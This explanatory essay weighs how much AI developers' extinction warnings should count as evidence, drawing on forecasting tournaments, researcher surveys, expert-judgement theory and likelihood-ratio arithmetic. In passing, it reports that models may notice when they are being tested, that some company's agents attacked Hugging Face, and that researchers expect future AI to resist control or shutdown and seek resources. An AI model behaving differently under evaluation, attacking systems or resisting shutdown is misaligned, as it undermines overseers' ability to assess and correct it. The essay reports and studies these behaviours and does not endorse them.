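An estimate like Hubinger's depends on what AI systems do now, what they will soon be able to do, how people and institutions will respond, and how likely the whole chain of events is to end in catastrophe. A developer can know a great deal about one of these and almost nothing about another.

Developers know the most about their current systems. They can study a model before anyone else uses it, and they have the records of its training and failures. Outsiders learned whose agents had attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI told them. But developers' knowledge has gaps. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* quotes a draft prospectus for Anthropic's share sale, in which the company concedes that models may notice when someone is testing them and says this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".

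Developers also have an advantage in predicting what AI will be able to do over the next year or so, because they see unreleased models and the early results of new methods. This advantage should shrink for longer forecasts, which depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

AI developers have much less of an advantage in predicting how people will respond. Someone can be very good at training language models without knowing how quickly a parliament can pass a law or how well a health agency would contain a new disease. Their own companies are an exception, and Coxon has useful evidence about the pressure inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He was worried about what the company would do as the pressure grew.

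Nobody has experience of the whole chain of events that would lead from AI to human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, says in the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) that predictions of extinction from AI are "better understood as prophecies" than as expert forecasts. He argues that they all rely on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He and his colleagues studied nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) as possible routes. They couldn't rule out extinction, but they concluded that anyone trying to cause it would face major obstacles. Most of the people who understand those obstacles, such as epidemiologists and nuclear planners, don't work for AI companies.

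An example with invented numbers shows how much this division of knowledge can matter. Suppose a developer gives a 60 per cent chance that someone builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50 per cent chance that it then acts against people, a 60 per cent chance that people fail to stop it, and a 60 per cent chance that the result is extinction rather than a lesser disaster. Multiplying these gives 10.8 per cent, close to Hubinger's figure. Someone who accepted the first two numbers but halved the last two, where the developer has less special knowledge, would get 2.7 per cent.

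### When experts deserve trust

In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson could choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the experts give
- how many other experts agree with them
- what other experts think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

Goldman thought track records might be the most useful of these. Most people can't check an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether the predicted eclipse happens.

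People who understand AI about equally well can reach opposite conclusions about its dangers. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for research that led to modern AI. Hinton and Bengio think AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun puts the probability at effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*). LeCun argues that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that an intelligent machine would not necessarily want to dominate anyone. Their credentials therefore don't settle the dispute, and none of the three has a track record of predicting extinctions.

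In a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement and Klein had studied firefighters who made good decisions in seconds. The situation must contain regular patterns that make outcomes predictable, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Experienced nurses in neonatal wards meet both conditions, and can sometimes recognise an infection in a premature baby before blood tests detect it. People who pick shares or make long-range political forecasts generally don't meet them, however confident they feel.

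Kahneman and Klein also warned that professionals may be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, and may not notice where their skill ends. An AI researcher who changes a training method often finds out within days or weeks whether the change worked, but no researcher has had feedback on a forecast of human extinction. A developer's intuition that a model will soon manage a certain task therefore deserves more trust than the same person's intuition that AI will probably kill everyone.

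These conditions apply to intuition, but people can also have good explicit arguments about events they have never seen. The engineers who expected chip speeds to stall, for example, had measured the leaking current. If a developer gives such an argument, others can judge it on its merits. Without one, the developer's percentage is weak evidence about the whole chain.

### A tournament between experts and forecasters

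AI experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the risk of extinction in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, organized it. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, the participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of them experts on AI. They made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, with prizes for good explanations.

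Nobody will be able to check forecasts for 2100 for a long time, so the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. The table gives median estimates for AI. Its last two rows cover the 20 per cent of each group who best predicted other people's forecasts.

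| Group | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.38% | 2.13% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters who best predicted others | 0.0001% | 0.088% | 1.82% |
| AI experts who best predicted others | 0.0003% | 0.24% | 3% |

The people who best understood what others thought were less worried about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also found that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. This counts slightly against the high estimates. But the last row of the table represents only five people, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting one another. They are a fairly small community and had often discussed forecasts together, so they may simply have known their friends' opinions.

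After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. The gap shrank only from ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AI became that capable, which is the part of the question where technical knowledge helps least.

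The experts were also an unusual group. In the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers point out that 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. One reader suggests that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world may be unusually open to strange ideas.

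In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran another project with 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The division over AI risk therefore matches the division between superforecasters and domain experts quite closely, though some experts are sceptics too.

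### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters and the domain experts had both underestimated AI. Across four tests of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent. The biggest surprise was AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which the superforecasters had given 2.3 per cent and the experts 8.6 per cent.

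The experts may have been more accurate about AI only because they expect rapid progress in their own fields, and AI did progress rapidly. In climate technology, the experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were further from the truth. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, compared with $4.50 from the superforecasters and an actual cost of $7.50.

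Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than they would have by assuming that nothing would change, or that current trends would continue. Their accuracy also did not correlate significantly with their estimates of long-term risk. So the scores give no reason to prefer either the 3 per cent or the 0.38 per cent estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a panel that surveys experts repeatedly. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of AI laboratory heads' warnings about imminent superintelligence. According to a commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute later revised its report on the panel because of an error involving a question that asked forecasters to predict other panellists'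 judgements.

The panel may have been too cautious, as the tournament's participants were. Its median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The Los Angeles Times reports that a mathematician working on the problem essentially accused OpenAI of plagiarism, which the company denied.

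In the panel's 2026 forecasts, superforecasters no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expects that by 2028 AI will succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert expects this by 2030 and the public by 2037. In a later survey, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel considered the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity. Many of the survey's questions required forecasters to assume a particular rate of AI progress, which helps to separate their views about capability from their views about its consequences.

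### What AI researchers believe

The Hindustan Times article *America's great AI freakout has begun* calls the view that AI will lead to human extinction "a fringe opinion among industry experts". That is fair if it means that few experts think extinction is the most likely outcome, but many think the risk is substantial. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, and according to Field, roughly 40 per cent of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10 per cent.

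The figures depend on how the question is worded. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similar disempowerment in any way gave a median answer of 5 per cent. Other researchers were asked a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 per cent. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the researchers can't have had precise probabilities in mind.

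Members of the public are even more sensitive to wording. In one of the tournament's surveys, their estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the answer format would affect experts less, because most had already considered the subject.

To find out why experts disagree, Field emailed 1,090 people in 2024, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. The respondents fell roughly into two groups. One saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to think that it would have no goals of its own and that people could always switch it off. The other saw future AI as an agent that might resist control. Overall, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per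 cent thought that such risks were generally overstated.

The respondents who were least worried also knew least about AI safety research. About 63 per cent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to protect themselves and gain resources. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent thought we could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

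Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with this research. The causation could also run the other way, because people already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. When he gave the participants short articles, their opinions barely changed, which suggests that a little more information wouldn't settle the disagreement. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was weak, at −0.23, so this knowledge accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion.

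Safety researchers were by far the most worried group, but there were at most about ten of them, and the majority came from the fellowship programme that funded the study. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to apply for such a programme. Because the existence of the danger is in dispute, agreement among people who chose their careers because they believed in it is weaker evidence than it looks. A geologist's belief in earthquakes isn't suspect for this reason, since nobody disputes that earthquakes happen.

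### Motives and costs

Salon says AI companies flatter themselves by thinking they could build something that ends humanity, and suggests that the fear also attracts investment. It cites Sam Altman, who warned energy companies about AI attacks on the power grid while offering them OpenAI products that might help. A Los Angeles Times columnist calls this kind of warning "doom-bragging".

The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, also thought some of the messages might be "PR and marketing", since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares. But she was shocked enough to plead with investors not to put money into a company with such values. Her reaction shows a problem with the marketing explanation, because a warning may convince one investor that the product is powerful but scare another away. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

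Anthropic's prospectus, which it made public in October 2026, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is weak evidence of danger, because the law requires companies to disclose risks when they sell shares and their lawyers have good reason to include remote ones. The warnings are still unusually long. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares Anthropic's 93 pages of risks with 38 for SpaceX. The draft prospectus also argued that AI could change the economy more profoundly than electricity did, which fits Bender's view that claims of danger and claims of power go together.

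Coxon's case is different because his warning cost him shares in Anthropic. He resigned after four months, two months before he would have received any, so he no longer gained if the company's value rose. Courts often give extra weight to statements against the speaker's interest, because people seldom invent things that harm them. The lost shares are good evidence that Coxon was sincere, though he could still be wrong.

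Hubinger's motives are more mixed. He still works for Anthropic, and it can't have been easy to say publicly that his employer has no plan for the problem he works on. But warnings about alignment also make his field look more important.

The sceptics have interests too. LeCun was a senior scientist at Meta, which benefited from releasing its models freely and would have been hurt by tight restrictions on them. He has since founded a company pursuing an alternative to large language models. Disqualifying everyone with a financial interest would exclude nearly everyone who understands the technology. A more useful question is how a person's interest affects the chance that they would give a warning if the danger weren't real.

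### How far a warning should change an estimate

Suppose someone starts with a 2 per cent probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, which is what the Jeffreys prior gives after 24 technologies have caused none. If 1,000 technologies each had that probability, about 20 would be dangerous and 980 would be safe. Suppose developers warn about 30 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. They would give 6 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so a technology with a warning would have a 6 in 104 chance of being dangerous, or 5.8 per cent.

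The 30 and 10 per cent figures affect the answer only through their ratio, which is 3. Statisticians call this the **likelihood ratio**. Here it is how many times likelier a warning is when the danger is real than when it is not. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A probability of 2 per cent is odds of 1 to 49, and a ratio of 3 makes them 3 to 49, which is 5.8 per cent again. A ratio of 10 would make them 10 to 49, or 17 per cent. If warnings were equally likely either way, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 2 per cent.

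Developers' warnings are stronger evidence when developers have private knowledge, because seeing alarming results gives them a reason to warn that they wouldn't otherwise have. Commercial motives weaken that evidence by giving companies a reason to warn even when there is no real danger. If a company had an 80 per cent chance of warning about a real danger and a 70 per cent chance of warning without one, its warning would raise the estimated probability of danger only from 2 to about 2.3 per cent.

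Someone's earlier opinions also affect the ratio. Before 2023, Hinton thought AI smarter than people was decades away, and he left Google that year partly to speak freely about AI's dangers. A change of mind like that is more informative than a warning from someone who entered the field because of the danger. But anyone who took Hinton's view into account in 2023 shouldn't count it again just because he repeated it on television in 2026.

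The four questions limit how high the likelihood ratio can be. If a catastrophe depends mostly on decisions that governments and companies haven't made yet, developers will see much the same evidence today whether or not one eventually happens, so their warnings can't be much likelier in one case than in the other. A ratio of 10 may be reasonable for a warning that the next model will be able to break into well-defended computers. For a warning of extinction within ten years, a ratio of 2 or 3 seems easier to defend, although nobody can measure it.

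### Why many warnings may count as little more than one

The warnings of September 2026 weren't independent, so their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied together. If five developers gave independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, the combined ratio would be 3⁵, or 243, which would raise a probability of 2 per cent to 83 per cent.

Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Their agreement adds no evidence, since they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. Most real colleagues think for themselves to some extent. Suppose that after the first warning, each of the other four developers has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing if the danger is real and an 80 per cent chance if it isn't. Each agreement then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.125. The first warning alone raises the estimate from 2 to 5.8 per cent, and all five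 together raise it to 8.9 per cent.

Developers at the same company see the same test results, read the same internal discussions and often knew one another before they joined. Coxon told WIRED that his phrases about a "crunch time" for humanity were "literal quotes from my colleagues at Anthropic". That makes him a good witness to what people at Anthropic think, but also suggests that part of his warning repeats theirs.

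The pattern Marks described, in which senior staff worry more, has at least two possible explanations. Senior staff may know alarming things that others don't. But former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic largely out of concern about safety, so its longest-serving staff may have been the most worried from the start. The same pattern at a company with no such history would be stronger evidence.

Agreement among the sceptics is also weaker evidence because their opinions are not fully independent. The superforecasters had talked to one another a lot, and critics of the AI industry often quote the same few people. The most useful additional opinion would come from someone who has access to the evidence but different training, employers and friends from the people already consulted, such as an engineer who joined an AI laboratory expecting to find no real danger.

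### Whether developers' reassurances fail too

If premise 5 is right about how badly inventors judge consequences, their reassurances are no better as evidence than their warnings. A sceptic who relies on this premise can't also cite LeCun's near-zero estimate, or Anthropic's statement that its present models pose little risk, as expert evidence that AI is safe.

The premise that developers' warnings are worthless as evidence can't lower anyone's estimate of the risk, even if it is right. Worthless warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they leave an estimate unchanged, whether it began at 2 per cent or 20. The case for a low probability then depends entirely on the other four premises.

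Warnings and reassurances aren't always equally weak evidence, however. If inventors mostly fail to notice dangers, as Midgley did with CFCs, their silence is weaker evidence than their warnings. In the example of 1,000 technologies, developers say nothing about 14 of the dangerous ones and 882 of the safe ones, so their silence lowers the estimated chance of danger only from 2 to about 1.6 per cent, while a warning raises it to 5.8 per cent. Silence would be the stronger evidence if inventors were so impressed by their own work that they warned about nearly everything.

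It is also consistent to believe Hubinger when he says that present models are low risk while doubting his figure of more than 10 per cent, because his company can test present models but the figure is about the whole chain. A developer's promise that superintelligence would certainly be safe would deserve just as much doubt, since it would also be a claim about the whole chain. Anthropic was less confident about the present by August 2026, when it said in a risk assessment that it still considered the danger low but saw "early signs of potential acceleration" in AI research.

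Cowen's version of the premise, that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical technology, is harder for sceptics to use than Ball's, because it also rules out confident forecasts of safety, whether from economists, historians or developers. Ball's version singles out the industry, which leaves room to trust independent experts, but many of those experts are worried too. Academics made up about two thirds of Field's respondents, and on average they agreed at least as strongly as the whole sample, which included safety researchers, that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.
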